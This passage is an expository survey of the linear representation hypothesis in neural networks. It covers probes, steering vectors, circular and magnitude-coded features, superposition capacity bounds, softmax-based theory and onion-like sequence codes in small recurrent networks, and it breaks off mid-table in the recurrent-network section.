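# Non-linear and context-dependent features in neural networks, and the linear representation hypothesis

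## What the linear representation hypothesis claims, and four ways it can fail

The linear representation hypothesis (LRH) is the claim that each property a neural network tracks, such as the language of a text or the mood of a film review, has its own direction in the space of the network's internal states, which are the numbers it computes as it runs. The further the internal state reaches along that direction, the more strongly the property is present. When several properties are present at once, their contributions add. Much research into the inner workings of language models assumes some version of this hypothesis. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby et al., 2026) counted two new papers that used the phrase in 2022 and 447 in 2025.

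In the same years, researchers found features arranged in circles, codes that store information in a vector's length instead of its direction, and directions that have different effects in different texts. These cases fit the hypothesis badly, but whether they refute it depends on which version is meant, because researchers have used the name for several distinct claims.

### Activations, features and directions

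A neural network is a chain of simple arithmetic steps grouped into layers. A typical layer multiplies its input numbers by weights set in training, adds the results, and applies a simple non-linear function such as ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. The list of numbers a network holds at one layer while processing one position of its input is called an activation. A list of d numbers, or vector, is also a point in d-dimensional space or an arrow from the origin to that point, so people describe activations in geometric terms. In a transformer, the architecture behind today's language models, each position in the text has a vector called the residual stream. Each layer takes this vector as input and adds its own output to it, and the model predicts the next word from the final vector.

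A feature is a property of the input that activations carry, such as "this is a weekday" or "40 characters so far". The word has no settled definition. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, which popularized the LRH, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) considered three definitions: any function of the input, any property a human can interpret, and any property that a large enough network would reliably devote a neuron to. They wrote with the third in mind but warned against committing to it too early.

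The idea behind the LRH is older than its name. In 2013 Mikolov and colleagues reported that relationships such as gender corresponded to a roughly constant difference between the word vectors a language model had learned. The difference between "king" and "queen" was roughly the same as the difference between "man" and "woman", so "king" minus "man" plus "woman" landed near "queen". The pattern did not hold consistently, however. Lee and colleagues recount that the GloVe word vectors scored 75% on one set of such analogies and under 30% on a larger and more varied set.

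Elhage and colleagues generalised the picture to any activation x:

x = f₁W₁ + f₂W₂ + f₃W₃ + …, or for short x = Σ fᵢWᵢ

Here Wᵢ is the direction for feature i, and fᵢ measures how strongly the feature is present. A feature can be a very complicated function of the input, such as whether a reply is sarcastic. Only the step from feature values to activation has to be linear.

There are several reasons to expect a linear code. A neuron computes a weighted sum of its inputs, which amounts to measuring how far the activation extends along one direction. A layer can therefore read a linearly stored feature in one step, while a feature stored another way would take more. A neuron that matches its input to a template also naturally produces a larger output for a better match. And once a network has learned how to respond to a direction, the response carries over to inputs far from those it trained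 on. Elhage and colleagues granted that non-linear codes are possible across several layers, but their intuition was that such codes are usually inefficient.

A d-dimensional activation has room for only d directions at exact right angles to each other, but the number of directions that are almost at right angles grows exponentially with d. Superposition uses these almost perpendicular directions to store more features than there are dimensions. This causes interference, because a readout along one direction also picks up a little of every other active feature. The interference is tolerable if features are sparse, meaning that only a few are active on any one input.

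### Reading directions and writing them

A linear probe tests whether an outside observer can read a feature from activations. The researcher labels a set of inputs ("French", "not French"), records the activations, and fits a weight vector w and a constant b so that w·x + b predicts the label. High accuracy on fresh inputs means that a flat boundary separates the two groups, but not that the network has a variable for the feature. A note in Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread describes a toy code with a separate neuron for each pairing of colour and shape. A probe for "red" would succeed on this code by adding up the neurons for red things, even though nothing in the code stands for red alone. *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition* (2024) points out that two features can also be separable by so small a margin that no feed-forward layer could make "both features are present"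 and "either feature is present" separable at its output. It proposes a stricter standard, which requires some readout w·x + b to come within a small error ε of the feature's true value on every input.

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is used to find directions without labeled examples. Its encoder turns each activation into a long list of coefficients, nearly all of them zero, and its decoder rebuilds the activation as the sum of the corresponding directions from a large learned dictionary. The SAE is trained to rebuild activations accurately from few nonzero coefficients. Researchers then try to name each direction by looking at the texts that activate it. The best-known example is a Golden Gate Bridge direction in Claude 3 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from 2024. Raising the activity of that direction during a run made the model write about the bridge. This is an example of steering, which means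 changing an activation mid-run, usually by adding a vector, to change the output.

A probe and a steering vector for the same feature can point in different directions, although both are lists of d numbers. Suppose W₁ = (1, 0) and W₂ = (1, 1), so that x = (f₁ + f₂, f₂). Adding (1, 0) to x raises f₁ by one and leaves f₂ unchanged, but reading f₁ requires taking the inner product of x with (1, −1). Yao, Li and Liu (2026), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action*, make the point in general. Changing the coordinates of the activations by an invertible matrix A turns a steering vector v into Av and a probe w into A⁻ᵀw, so no rule can match the two without first choosing how to measure angles. They conclude that the LRH is a family of hypotheses (about displacements, readouts, sums and subspaces), and that support for one does not automatically extend to the others.

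Researchers can use an interchange intervention to test what a part of an activation encodes. They run the model on a base input and a source input, replace that part of the base activation with the same part of the source activation, and let the base run continue. Suppose the base input is a question about which day comes two days after Monday, and the source input is about Thursday. If the copied part encodes the weekday and the model uses it, the answer should change from Wednesday to Saturday.

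The hard part is knowing what to cut, because feature directions seldom line up with individual coordinates. Distributed alignment search (DAS) learns the cut. In the notation of Lee and colleagues, the new activation is

Rᵀ[(I − Π)R h_b + ΠR h_s]

where h_b and h_s are the base and source activations. R is a rotation to a new set of axes, Π keeps a fixed number of the new coordinates and sets the rest to zero, and Rᵀ rotates back. The base thus keeps its own values outside a chosen subspace and receives the source's values inside it. The researcher fixes the size of the subspace beforehand, and training adjusts R until the swap changes the output as the hypothesis predicts.

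### What "linear" has to mean

The formula x = Σ fᵢWᵢ can be taken in more than one way, and in July 2024 Chris Olah, a co-author of *Toy Models*, conceded that the original wording had been confusing. The occasion was a paper by Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024), *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, which reported circles of weekdays and months inside language models. Writing in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024), Olah separated the claim that features are one-dimensional from the claim that they behave linearly in the mathematical sense, and gave two conditions for linear behaviour:

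- Composition as addition: the vector for two features together is the sum of the vectors for each alone.
- Intensity as scaling: more of a feature makes its vector longer without turning it.

Neither condition limits a feature to one dimension. For example, a feature's values could lie along a curve, with a ray from the origin through each point. Moving outward along a ray raises the intensity, and moving from one ray to another changes the meaning. A probe or steering vector for one value chosen in advance still works, because it needs only that value's ray. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) likewise allows a change of angle to change the meaning, provided that intensity scales linearly. Olah considers mathematical linearity the property that matters. Most existing methods can adapt if some features turn out to need several dimensions, but if addition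 or scaling fails, even how to interpret a network's weights becomes an open question again.

Olah tentatively suggested using continuity to distinguish one multi-dimensional feature from several one-dimensional features that happen to occur together. For example, if a model places "midnight on Tuesday" between Tuesday and Wednesday, that favours a single continuous feature. He expected the definitions to change.

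Features can be one-dimensional and linearly readable and still fail to sum to the activation, as Lucius Bushnaq argues in *The features a model thinks in do not need to form a basis*. His example has a thousand animals stored in a fifty-dimensional space whose axes are attributes such as size and furriness. Some parts of the network read the elephant direction to look up facts about elephants, and others read the size direction, which also serves for houses and economies. The animal features sum to the whole activation, and so do the attribute features, so adding up all 1,050 gives twice the activation. A reader objected that such a network has no elephant feature, since it cannot represent an elephant apart from an elephant's usual attributes. Bushnaq replied that parts of the network still respond to that particular combination, and that a description in attributes alone would turn each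 of those parts into fifty connections that are hard to interpret. I don't see how to settle this from activations alone, because the answer depends on what later layers do with them.

Lewis Smith, who works on interpretability at Google DeepMind but was writing for himself, distinguished two versions of the LRH in *The 'strong' feature hypothesis could be wrong* (2024). On the weak LRH, some or many of the features a network uses are linear directions, while on the strong LRH, all or the vast majority are. Smith thought the weak version was well supported but the strong one was speculative, because finding many linear features is not much evidence that there are no non-linear ones. A plan to list every feature of a model and check each for danger makes sense only if something close to the strong version is true.

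*A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (Peng, Kleinberg and Garg, 2026) derives predictions from a strong version of the hypothesis. It assumes that every representation is exactly a sum of at most K directions from a much larger dictionary, and that the directions are spread out enough to keep sparse combinations distinguishable. If the features also occur in rich enough combinations, no other dictionary describes the same data equally efficiently. As SAEs grow, they should then recover more and more of these features. In two large text-embedding models, about 70% of the features in SAEs with roughly 4,000 directions had matches in every larger SAE, up to 131,072 directions. This is evidence against SAE directions being mere by-products of dictionary size. It is weaker evidence that SAEs can recover all the features, since they could keep finding the same common directions while other features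 lie on curves.

Lee and colleagues instead narrowed the claim so that an experiment could refute it. They object that no counterexample can refute the weak LRH, which says only that some features are represented linearly, because a defender can always reply that the feature in question is not one of them. Their version specifies a model M, a location l inside it (usually a layer), a feature, a distribution D of inputs, a loss that measures errors in reading the feature, and a tolerance ε. The feature is linearly represented at l if some matrix W and constant b keep the average loss of W·x + b over D at or below ε, where x is the activation at l. The result may change if any of these choices changes. The standard example is a network trained on transcripts of the board game Othello, where linear probes for "black" and "white" pieces reached only 62–75% accuracy, but probes for "mine" and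 "yours" reached 99% at the fourth layer.

The definition so far covers only whether a network forms a representation. Testing whether the network also uses it requires an intervention. The researcher alters the activation to change the feature, then checks whether the output changes in the corresponding way. A probe can detect a feature that fails this test, for example because the network computes it but no later layer uses it.

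### Seven weekdays on a circle

If the days of the week lie on a circle of radius 1, with Monday at angle 0 and day k at angle 2πk/7, then day k has coordinates (cos 2πk/7, sin 2πk/7). The inner product of each day's vector with Monday's is 1 for Monday, 0.62 for Tuesday and Sunday, −0.22 for Wednesday and Saturday, and −0.90 for Thursday and Friday. A threshold of 0.8 isolates Monday, and by symmetry the same method works for every other day, so seven linear probes would all be perfectly accurate. But under the stricter standard, where the readout should be 1 for Monday and 0 for every other day, even the best choice of w and b misses by 0.40 on some day.

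No single axis gives the order of the days. An axis that did so would have to produce readings that rise at every step from Monday to Sunday, or fall at every step. Along an axis at angle φ, the step from day k to day k + 1 changes the reading by

−2 sin(π/7) · sin(2πk/7 + π/7 − φ).

The sign depends on the last sine, whose argument changes by 257 degrees between the first step of the week and the sixth. A sine keeps the same sign for at most 180 degrees, so the readings must switch between rising and falling at some point in the week, whichever day it starts on.

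The circular arrangement also affects steering. Adding the vector from Monday to Tuesday to the point for Tuesday gives a point between the directions of Tuesday and Wednesday, at distance 1.58 from the origin and so well outside the unit circle, rather than the point for Wednesday. A rotation by 2π/7 moves each day to the next. For a fixed number of days the rotation is a linear map, but each number of days needs a different rotation, so a network that adds days to a date cannot do it by adding a weekday vector and a number vector.

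### A feature that needs one more layer

Let a and b be two bits stored along separate directions, so that x = aW₁ + bW₂. The feature of interest is a XOR b, which is 1 when exactly one of the bits is 1.

Any linear readout of x has the form r(a, b) = αa + βb + c. Whatever the constants, r(0, 0) + r(1, 1) equals r(1, 0) + r(0, 1), since both sums come to α + β + 2c. To detect XOR, the readout would have to be above some threshold for (1, 0) and (0, 1) and below it for (0, 0) and (1, 1). The two sums would then differ, so no such readout exists. Two neurons in the next layer are enough to change this:

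| a | b | h₁ = ReLU(a + b) | h₂ = ReLU(a + b − 1) | h₁ − 2h₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 |

The last column equals a XOR b, and it is a linear function of h₁ and h₂. The layer can write that value along a new direction in the residual stream, after which XOR is an ordinary linear feature. The first layer already had the information, because a and b determine it, but not in a form that one linear step could reach. If that layer had instead given each of the four combinations of a and b its own direction, a linear probe could have read XOR there directly. This is why Elhage and colleagues remarked that linearity depends on what one counts as the features.

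### Four departures

Curved and multi-dimensional features, such as the weekday circle, are consistent with both of Olah's conditions as long as different values lie on different rays. They contradict only the older claim that every feature is a single direction, and finding a circle is not enough to disprove even that claim. In *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026) trained small autoencoders on lists of words that occur together in Wikipedia text. The twelve months formed a circle even though each month was a separate yes-or-no feature with its own direction. The paper also describes a case in which intensity as scaling fails. If a network uses a coordinate as the value of a cosine, doubling the coordinate gives a different cosine value, or an impossible one, rather than a stronger version of the same value.

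In a magnitude code, intensity as scaling fails by design. Suppose a network stores a two-letter sequence as the sum of two vectors, one per letter. Each vector's direction encodes whether the letter is A or B, and its length encodes the slot, with length 1 for the first and 0.1 for the second. Multiplying the vector for "A in the second slot" by ten then turns it into "A in the first slot". Addition still holds, but a linear probe cannot read the second letter. The sequences AA, AB, BA and BB lie in that order on a straight line, so the second letter alternates between A and B along it, and no single cut separates the As from the Bs. Small recurrent networks have learned codes of this general kind.

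Features computed across layers, like XOR, meet both conditions once the computation has finished. Before then, the feature has no vector to which the conditions could apply. Such features cast doubt on the hope that a catalogue of directions amounts to an explanation. Smith gives the example of a direction for Arabic text, which shows how the network represents the result but not how it recognises Arabic.

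Composition as addition can fail when a feature's direction depends on context. The formula x = Σ fᵢWᵢ gives each feature one fixed direction Wᵢ, whatever else is in the input. *Relational Composition in Neural Networks* (Wattenberg and Viégas, 2024) shows why a network might need something more flexible. A plain sum represents an unordered set, so a duck perched on a capybara gets the same vector as a capybara perched on a duck. A network could distinguish them by multiplying each concept's vector by a matrix that depends on its role. "Duck" would then have one direction when the duck is on top and another when it is underneath. Sums may still hold within each role, but no single duck direction would work for both.

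Sometimes a feature's direction stays the same across contexts and only its effect varies. This breaks neither condition, because both concern how activations encode a feature, not what later layers do with it. Non-linear layers should produce variable effects. If a neuron computes ReLU(z), adding 1 to z changes nothing when z is −2 but raises the output by 1 when z is 2. The same steering vector can therefore have no effect in one text and a strong effect in another, while a probe reads the feature equally well in both.

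## What mathematical results say about linear and curved storage

Superposition lets a layer store more features than it has dimensions, and how many more depends on how later layers read them. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (Garg, Kleinberg and Peng, 2026) separates storing features from reading them, which discussions of the LRH often treat as one question. In the paper's terms, a layer represents m features linearly if its activation is x = Az, where z lists the m feature values and each column aᵢ of the matrix A is one feature's direction. This is the sum Σ fᵢWᵢ in matrix form. The features are also linearly accessible if each has a probe vector bᵢ whose inner product with x is within ε of the feature's value. The problem is to find how many dimensions d the layer needs for the probes to work on every combination of at most k active features.

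### What linear reading costs

If later layers can use any decoding method, about k log(m/k) dimensions are enough. This is a classical result from compressed sensing, the study of how to recover a sparse list of numbers from a few measurements. The decoder selects the list z with the smallest sum of absolute values among all those that would produce the observed x. It solves for all the features together, so it can attribute each part of x to the right feature and recover z exactly.

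A linear probe reads one feature at a time and cannot correct for the others, so its reading contains a term zⱼ⟨bᵢ, aⱼ⟩ for every other active feature j. If each of these terms is smaller than ε/k, their sum stays below ε. Random directions satisfy this condition once d is of order k² log m, so that many dimensions are enough. Garg and colleagues also proved that linear reading needs at least order (k²/log k) log(m/k) dimensions. With fewer, some probe would pick up more than ε/k from each of at least 2k other features. At least k of those contributions would have the same sign, so an input with only k of those same-sign features active would make the reading wrong by more than ε.

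For a million features with 50 active at once, using natural logarithms and leaving out all constants, the formulas give:

| Way of reading | Formula | Dimensions |
|---|---|---|
| Non-linear, sufficient | k log(m/k) | about 500 |
| Linear, necessary | (k²/log k) log(m/k) | about 6,300 |
| Linear, sufficient | k² log m | about 34,500 |

The missing constants can change these figures a great deal. In the last row, where the proof gives the constant, random directions work once d exceeds about 4k² ln(m)/ε². With ε = 0.5, just tight enough for a threshold to tell an absent feature (0) from a present one (1), this comes to about 553,000 dimensions, which is 16 times the figure in the table and more than half the number of features. The constant in the lower bound is unknown, so the true minimum could be well below 6,300. Whatever the constants, the formulas imply that doubling the number of active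 features roughly doubles the number of dimensions needed for non-linear reading and nearly quadruples the number needed for linear reading.

The lower bound also requires ε to exceed √5·k^(3/2)/√m. In this example, that means ε above 0.79, which is too loose to tell whether a feature is present or absent. A companion theorem covers this case for features that are either 0 or 1. It requires only that some threshold separate inputs with a feature from those without it, and it gives the same lower bound whenever k is below √m. The bound still holds if the probe has a bias and an activation function such as ReLU, so it also applies to a further layer of neurons that each read one feature.

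The same paper shows that features can be read linearly even when their directions are far from perpendicular to each other, contrary to a common picture of superposition. Linear reading requires each probe to be almost perpendicular to the other features' directions. Garg and colleagues constructed a code in which all the feature directions include one large vector and all the probes include another. The feature directions then point nearly the same way, as do the probes, but the readings are still accurate. Feature directions must be almost perpendicular to each other only if the directions and probes all have lengths close to 1.

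### Typical inputs cost less

The k² in these bounds comes from the worst case, in which all the interference has the same sign. Two random unit vectors in d dimensions have an inner product of typical size 1/√d. If k such terms have the same sign, they add up to about k/√d, but if their signs are random, they mostly cancel, leaving about √k/√d. Keeping the total below ε therefore takes about k²/ε² dimensions in the first case and k/ε² in the second. Both estimates leave out a logarithmic factor that comes from having m features to read.

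Vompa (2026), in *High-Probability Guarantees for Linear Accessibility in Feature Superposition*, turned this into a guarantee for any set of k active features chosen before the feature directions are drawn at random. Without other noise, 2k ln(2m/δ)/ε² dimensions keep every reading's error within ε with probability at least 1 − δ. For the same million features with 50 active, an error of up to 0.5 and a 1% chance of failure, about 7,600 dimensions are enough, instead of 553,000.

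The results are compatible because Garg and colleagues require one set of directions to work for every combination of 50 features, whereas Vompa allows a given set to fail on some combinations. In practice, it matters which combinations fail, and a trained network's directions are not random. Vompa gives the example of "Christmas" and "December", which may have similar directions because they often occur together. The interference then helps the network read both, but it would not help with "Christmas in July".

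All these bounds assume linear storage, so any reason to expect training to produce it must come from a separate argument. Garg and colleagues leave open how many features a layer could store non-linearly while later layers still read them linearly.

### Why training might produce directions

A language model turns a context x, such as "The ruler of a kingdom is a", into a vector λ(x), and it has a vector γ(y) for each possible next word y. The softmax function makes the probability of y proportional to exp(λ(x)·γ(y)). Training with the cross-entropy loss raises the probability of the word that actually came next. For any two words, the softmax formula gives

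log [P(queen | x) / P(king | x)] = λ(x)·(γ(queen) − γ(king)).

*On the Origins of Linear Representations in Large Language Models* (Jiang, Rajendran and colleagues, 2024) uses this to explain why "queen" minus "king" should be parallel to "woman" minus "man". It treats each word as a list of yes-or-no concepts, some of which the context settles. The example context settles that the next word is about royalty but leaves its gender open. Suppose that, in every context that leaves gender open, the odds of the female word against the male word are the same for both pairs. Then the two difference vectors have the same inner product with every such λ(x), so they can differ only in directions orthogonal to all of these λ(x).

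Equal odds are a strong assumption, which holds if the concepts are independent of each other. A second theorem does not require it and applies to contexts that determine the gender. After such a context, the wrong word should have a probability of zero, which softmax can approach but never reach. Gradient descent, the standard training method, therefore keeps lengthening the difference vector. The vector's direction converges to the one that separates "female" contexts from "male" contexts by the widest margin. The separation problem is the same for both word pairs, so both differences converge to the same direction.

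The proof of the second theorem assumes a much simpler form of training, in which the context vectors stay fixed and there are only two contexts, one for each gender, with every other concept left open. Jiang and colleagues also trained models on data simulated from their concept model, and parallel differences appeared even when the concepts depended on each other in random ways. They confirmed some of the theory's predictions in Meta's language model LLaMA-2. The explanation applies only to concepts that show in a single next word, so it doesn't cover concepts such as sycophancy.

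### Which angles mean something

Park, Choe and Veitch (2023), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, started from the same softmax formula and connected three meanings of "linear representation": a shared difference between word vectors, a probe and a steering vector. Under this formula, the inner product of the word difference with λ(x) gives the log-odds, so the word difference is itself a probe. A steering vector for gender must raise the odds of female words without changing other odds, such as those of French against English. It must therefore be perpendicular to the word differences for language. Park et al. proved that a vector with these properties steers gender alone.

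The angle between two concepts' word differences is harder to interpret, because the change of coordinates that Yao and colleagues describe alters it but leaves all the model's probabilities the same. Training depends only on those probabilities, so it doesn't favor one set of angles over another. Parallel differences, however, stay parallel under this change. *Beyond the Black Box* (2026), a survey of theory about language models, reports a theorem that, under certain conditions, linear properties hold either in all models with the same output probabilities or in none.

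Park and colleagues defined the angles between concepts with a causal inner product, which makes two concepts perpendicular if they can vary independently. Gender and the choice between English and French qualify, because "king", "queen", "roi" and "reine" cover all four combinations. Under this inner product, a concept's probe and its steering vector are the same vector. To estimate the inner product, they assume that such concepts are uncorrelated across words drawn at random from the vocabulary. This leads to whitening, which rescales the word vectors until they are spread equally in every direction. Park, Choe and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models*, extended the method to hierarchies. They predicted, for example, that the vector for "animal" is perpendicular to the difference between "mammal" and "animal".

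In *The Geometry of Feelings and Nonsense in Large Language Models*, Golechha and Nandi (2024) objected that the method finds right angles almost everywhere. They ran the hierarchy paper's code on emotions and on meaningless categories, one of which contained "toaster", "penguin" and "submarine". Both gave results much like those for animals. Even joy and sadness were nearly perpendicular, although Golechha and Nandi expected them to point in opposite directions.

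A longer version, *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* (Golechha, Bushnaq and Nandi, 2024), explains why. The cosine between random vectors in n dimensions is typically about 1/√n in size, which is 0.02 in the 2,048-dimensional model they tested, Google's Gemma 2B. Whitening brings the word vectors even closer to perpendicular. If there are at least as many dimensions as words, it makes them exactly perpendicular, and any grouping of words then fits the prediction. Suppose a group's vector is the average of its members' vectors, so that the group {a, b, c} has the vector (a + b + c)/3. Subtracting this from a leaves (2a − b − c)/3, whose inner product with the group vector is (2 − 1 − 1)/9 = 0, whatever the three words mean. Golechha, Bushnaq and Nandi found the same geometry in random, untrained word vectors.

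Kiho Park replied in the comments to Golechha and Nandi's post. He pointed out that their plot did not include an estimate of the joy vector, and he calculated a cosine of 0.22 between joy and sadness. That is well above chance, but it is positive, so it does not make the two emotions opposites either. He also described new baselines in a revised version of the hierarchy paper:

- Replacing "animal" with a random parent concept made the right angle disappear. Lee and colleagues consider this nearly inevitable. A random vector r is almost perpendicular to "mammal", so the inner product of r with "mammal" minus r is close to −|r|², which is not zero.
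- Shuffling the word vectors kept the right angle, as the calculation with a, b and c would suggest, because the child's words were still among the parent's words.
- Estimating parent and child from separate sets of words removed the right angle for shuffled vectors but not for the real ones.

The last baseline, the most informative, suggests that the right angles in real hierarchies reflect something the model learned. But two concept directions being nearly perpendicular is not, on its own, evidence of such learning.

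*Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence* (2026) uses an even more local control. It keeps the word vectors and all the similarities between them, and shuffles only which word is assigned to each place in the hierarchy. The paper attributes the geometry to statistics about which words occur near each other in text, and these statistics can also produce curves.

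### From a table of word counts to a circle

*Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* (Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues, 2026) studies word-embedding models, which learn one vector per word from how often pairs of words occur near each other. A table can record how each pair's observed frequency compares with the frequency expected if the words were unrelated. If the vectors have enough dimensions, training makes the inner product of two word vectors approximately equal to the pair's entry in this table.

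Suppose that the entry for two months depends only on the gap between them. January and March then have the same entry as June and August, and December is as close to January as January is to February. Karkada and colleagues found that real text comes close to this pattern. The circle follows in a few steps:

1. Number the months j = 0 to 11 and let C(s) be the entry for months s apart, with C(s) = C(−s). Each row of the table is the row above it moved one place along, wrapping round at the end of the year.
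2. Give each month j the number cos(θj), where θ = 2πn/12 for some whole number n. Multiplying these twelve numbers by row i of the table gives Σ C(s) cos(θ(i + s)), summed over all twelve shifts s.
3. Expanding the cosine turns this into cos(θi) Σ C(s) cos(θs) − sin(θi) Σ C(s) sin(θs). The last sum is zero because the terms for s and −s cancel.
4. The table therefore returns the cosine pattern unchanged except for a factor λₙ = Σ C(s) cos(θs). The sine pattern returns with the same factor. These patterns are eigenvectors of the table, and λₙ is their eigenvalue.
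5. For the inner products to match the table, month j must have the coordinates √(λₙ/6) cos(2πnj/12) and √(λₙ/6) sin(2πnj/12) for each n from 1 to 5, up to a rotation of the whole space. (n = 0 adds the same number to every month, and n = 6 adds one coordinate that alternates in sign.)

For n = 1, the two coordinates place the months evenly around a circle. Higher values of n add higher-frequency waves. If the entry is 1 for a month with itself and halves with each month of separation, then λ₁ = 1.98, λ₂ = 0.98 and λ₃ = 0.61. The circle is the largest component, but it accounts for only 44% of the variation between months. The other components bend the loop out of the circle's plane, which a two-dimensional plot would not show.

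Years do not repeat in a cycle, so they form an open, rippled curve instead of a loop. Its coordinates are again sines and cosines. A linear probe can read the year from a weighted sum of these waves that approximately follows a straight line, and each additional wave makes the reading more precise. The probe can therefore recover the order of the values from this curve, which it could not do from the flat circle of weekdays.

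The proof covers word-embedding models, but Karkada and colleagues found that the predicted shapes also closely match activations inside large language models. They also removed every sentence that mentioned two months from the training text, and the months still formed a circle. They think this is because many other words vary with the time of year, which is enough to put the months in order. A circle of months is therefore weak evidence that a model uses the circle to calculate, since the statistics of the text could produce one anyway. It is also weak evidence that the months form a single feature, because small autoencoders have arranged twelve separate month features in a circle.

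### Distance along a curve

Modell, Rubin-Delanchy and Whiteley (2025), in *The Origins of Representation Manifolds in Large Language Models*, start from meaning instead of word counts. They define a feature as a set of values with distances between them, such as the number of days between two dates. They assume that each value has its own direction, that directions vary continuously with the values, and that for nearby values the cosine similarity is a smooth, decreasing function of the squared distance, g(d²).

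Two unit vectors with cosine c lie √(2 − 2c) apart. When the distance d between two meanings is small, c is about 1 + g′(0)d², so their vectors are about √(−2g′(0))·d apart. Adding up many small steps gives their theorem that the length of a path along the curve is proportional to the length of the corresponding path between meanings. The straight-line distance between two distant points does not have this property, because the line cuts across the curve. Distance along the curve is therefore the better measure of how closely two values are related.

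As a check, Modell and colleagues looked at the years 1900 to 1999 in GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI language model. The order of the years along the curve matched the calendar almost perfectly (rank correlation above 0.99). Colours in an OpenAI text-embedding model formed a bent loop in the order of the colour wheel. Modell and colleagues suggest that networks may curve their features because this lets later layers read more from them linearly. For example, if a value z has the coordinates 1, z and z², a linear probe can read any quadratic function of z, while from a simpler arc it might read only z itself.

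This theory does not quite fit the one based on word counts. Karkada and colleagues found that the entries for months and years fall off roughly exponentially with the gap between them, so for small gaps the similarity drops in proportion to the gap rather than its square. The separation between neighbouring points then shrinks only as the square root of the gap, and the length of a curve through ever more finely spaced values would grow without limit. For evenly spaced months or years, the length along the curve is still proportional to the number of steps, but the constant of proportionality depends on the spacing.

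Modell and colleagues also assume that each feature has its own subspace and that the features add, so their curves keep composition as addition.

### Proofs about the last layer, experiments in the middle

The softmax arguments of Jiang and colleagues and Park and colleagues rely on the model computing its output from an inner product between a context vector and a word vector. This is true only of the last layer. Lee and colleagues point out that the proofs therefore cannot justify claims about earlier layers, whose activations pass through further non-linear layers before the output.

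In experiments, however, linear structure tends to be clearest in the middle of a network. According to a survey by Lee and colleagues, probes and steering for sentiment work best in the middle layers and get worse towards the end, and middle layers are also best for political perspective. They also cite a study of hallucination, sycophancy and four other behaviours, which got its best results at layer 15 of a 28-layer model. By contrast, most of the non-linear representations in their survey, including a spiral of numbers used in addition, came from the last layer. Lee and colleagues regard the mismatch as an open problem.

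Lee and colleagues describe a 2025 study by Merullo and colleagues, which found that a linear map could take a model from a subject to a related object, such as from a country to its capital, when such pairs were common in the training text. The study found no such map for rarer pairs, such as companies and their chief executives. This is a correlation, so frequency may not be the cause.

Proofs can show that a code is possible, how many dimensions it needs, and what to expect from a network trained in a certain way on certain text, but not that a particular model uses the code, because that depends on whether the model meets their assumptions. Some assumptions are easy to check, for example by counting how often two months appear together. It is much harder to count k, the number of features active at once, because a researcher must already know what the model's features are. It is therefore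 unclear what value of k to use in the bounds for a real layer.

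## Small networks trained to test the hypothesis

Researchers who train a small network on an artificial task know from the task's design what information the network needs. They can also retrain the network at different sizes and compare rival accounts of its activations by intervening on them. This approach has produced the clearest known counterexample to the strong LRH, and also an apparent counterexample that disappeared once researchers looked for a different feature.

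### A sequence stored at different scales

Csordás, Manning and colleagues (2024), in *Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations*, trained gated recurrent units (GRUs), a type of recurrent network, to repeat random sequences of up to nine tokens drawn from 30 symbols. A recurrent network reads one token at a time and updates a single vector, its state, at each step. Unlike a transformer, it has no direct access to earlier tokens, so by the end of the sequence its state has to contain all of them. As the network repeats the sequence, each token it produces becomes its next input. Csordás and colleagues trained five networks at each of six sizes, from 48 to 1,024 units. The smallest networks repeated 95% of new sequences without an error, the next size 97%, and the rest essentially all of them.

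They tested three accounts of how the final state stores the sequence. The first, suggested by the LRH, is that each position has its own linear subspace. To test it, they used a variant of distributed alignment search that also learns how many dimensions each position takes up. Suppose the target output is "b d a c". The base sequence has the wrong tokens in the first and third positions, and the source sequence has the right tokens there but wrong ones elsewhere. If the subspaces for the first and third positions exist, copying them from source to base should make the network output "b d a c", and only an exact match counts as a success.

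In the second account, each pair of neighbouring tokens has its own subspace. This would be convenient for a network that receives its own output as input, because it could look up the pair that begins with the token it just produced and output the pair's second token.

The third account came from looking at the networks' gates. A GRU updates its state h by the rule

h_t = (1 − z_t) h_{t−1} + z_t u_t

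where u_t is new content, computed mainly from the current token, and the gate z_t is a number between 0 and 1 for each unit. In a network with 1,024 units, the gates of different units closed abruptly at different positions, so each group of units kept the token that was current when it closed. In a network with 64 units, all the gates closed gradually and together.

Closing the gate gradually gives each position its own scale. After three tokens, the state contains u₁ multiplied by z₁(1 − z₂)(1 − z₃), u₂ multiplied by z₂(1 − z₃), and u₃ multiplied by z₃. If the gate stayed at 0.5, these factors would be 0.125, 0.25 and 0.5, and the latest token would have the largest. If the gate falls from 0.5 to 0.18 and then to 0.07, the factors are 0.38, 0.17 and 0.07, so the first token has the largest and each later factor is less than half the one before.

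Csordás and colleagues call this an onion representation because the network reads it by peeling off one token at a time. The output layer picks the symbol whose direction best matches the state, which is initially the symbol of the first and largest token. The network then receives this token as input and subtracts its contribution, leaving the second token as the largest. The team also built a toy version in which each token is 0.4 times the size of the one before. All the later tokens together then add up to at most 0.4 + 0.16 + 0.064 + …, or about 0.67 times the current one, so they cannot outweigh it even if they are all the same symbol. Any ratio below 0.5 keeps this sum below 1. The toy version solved the task perfectly in all five training runs.

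To test the third account on the GRUs, Csordás and colleagues learned one vector per symbol and a formula for the scale at each position, made up mainly of an exponential decay. To replace one token with another, they subtracted the old symbol's vector from the new one's, multiplied the difference by the scale for that position, and added the result to the state. The table gives the share of sequences that came out exactly as intended:

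| Account of the code | 48 units | 64 | 128 | 256 | 512 | 1,024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One subspace per position | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.18 | 0.91 | 1.00 |
| One subspace per pair of tokens | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.54 | 0.97 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
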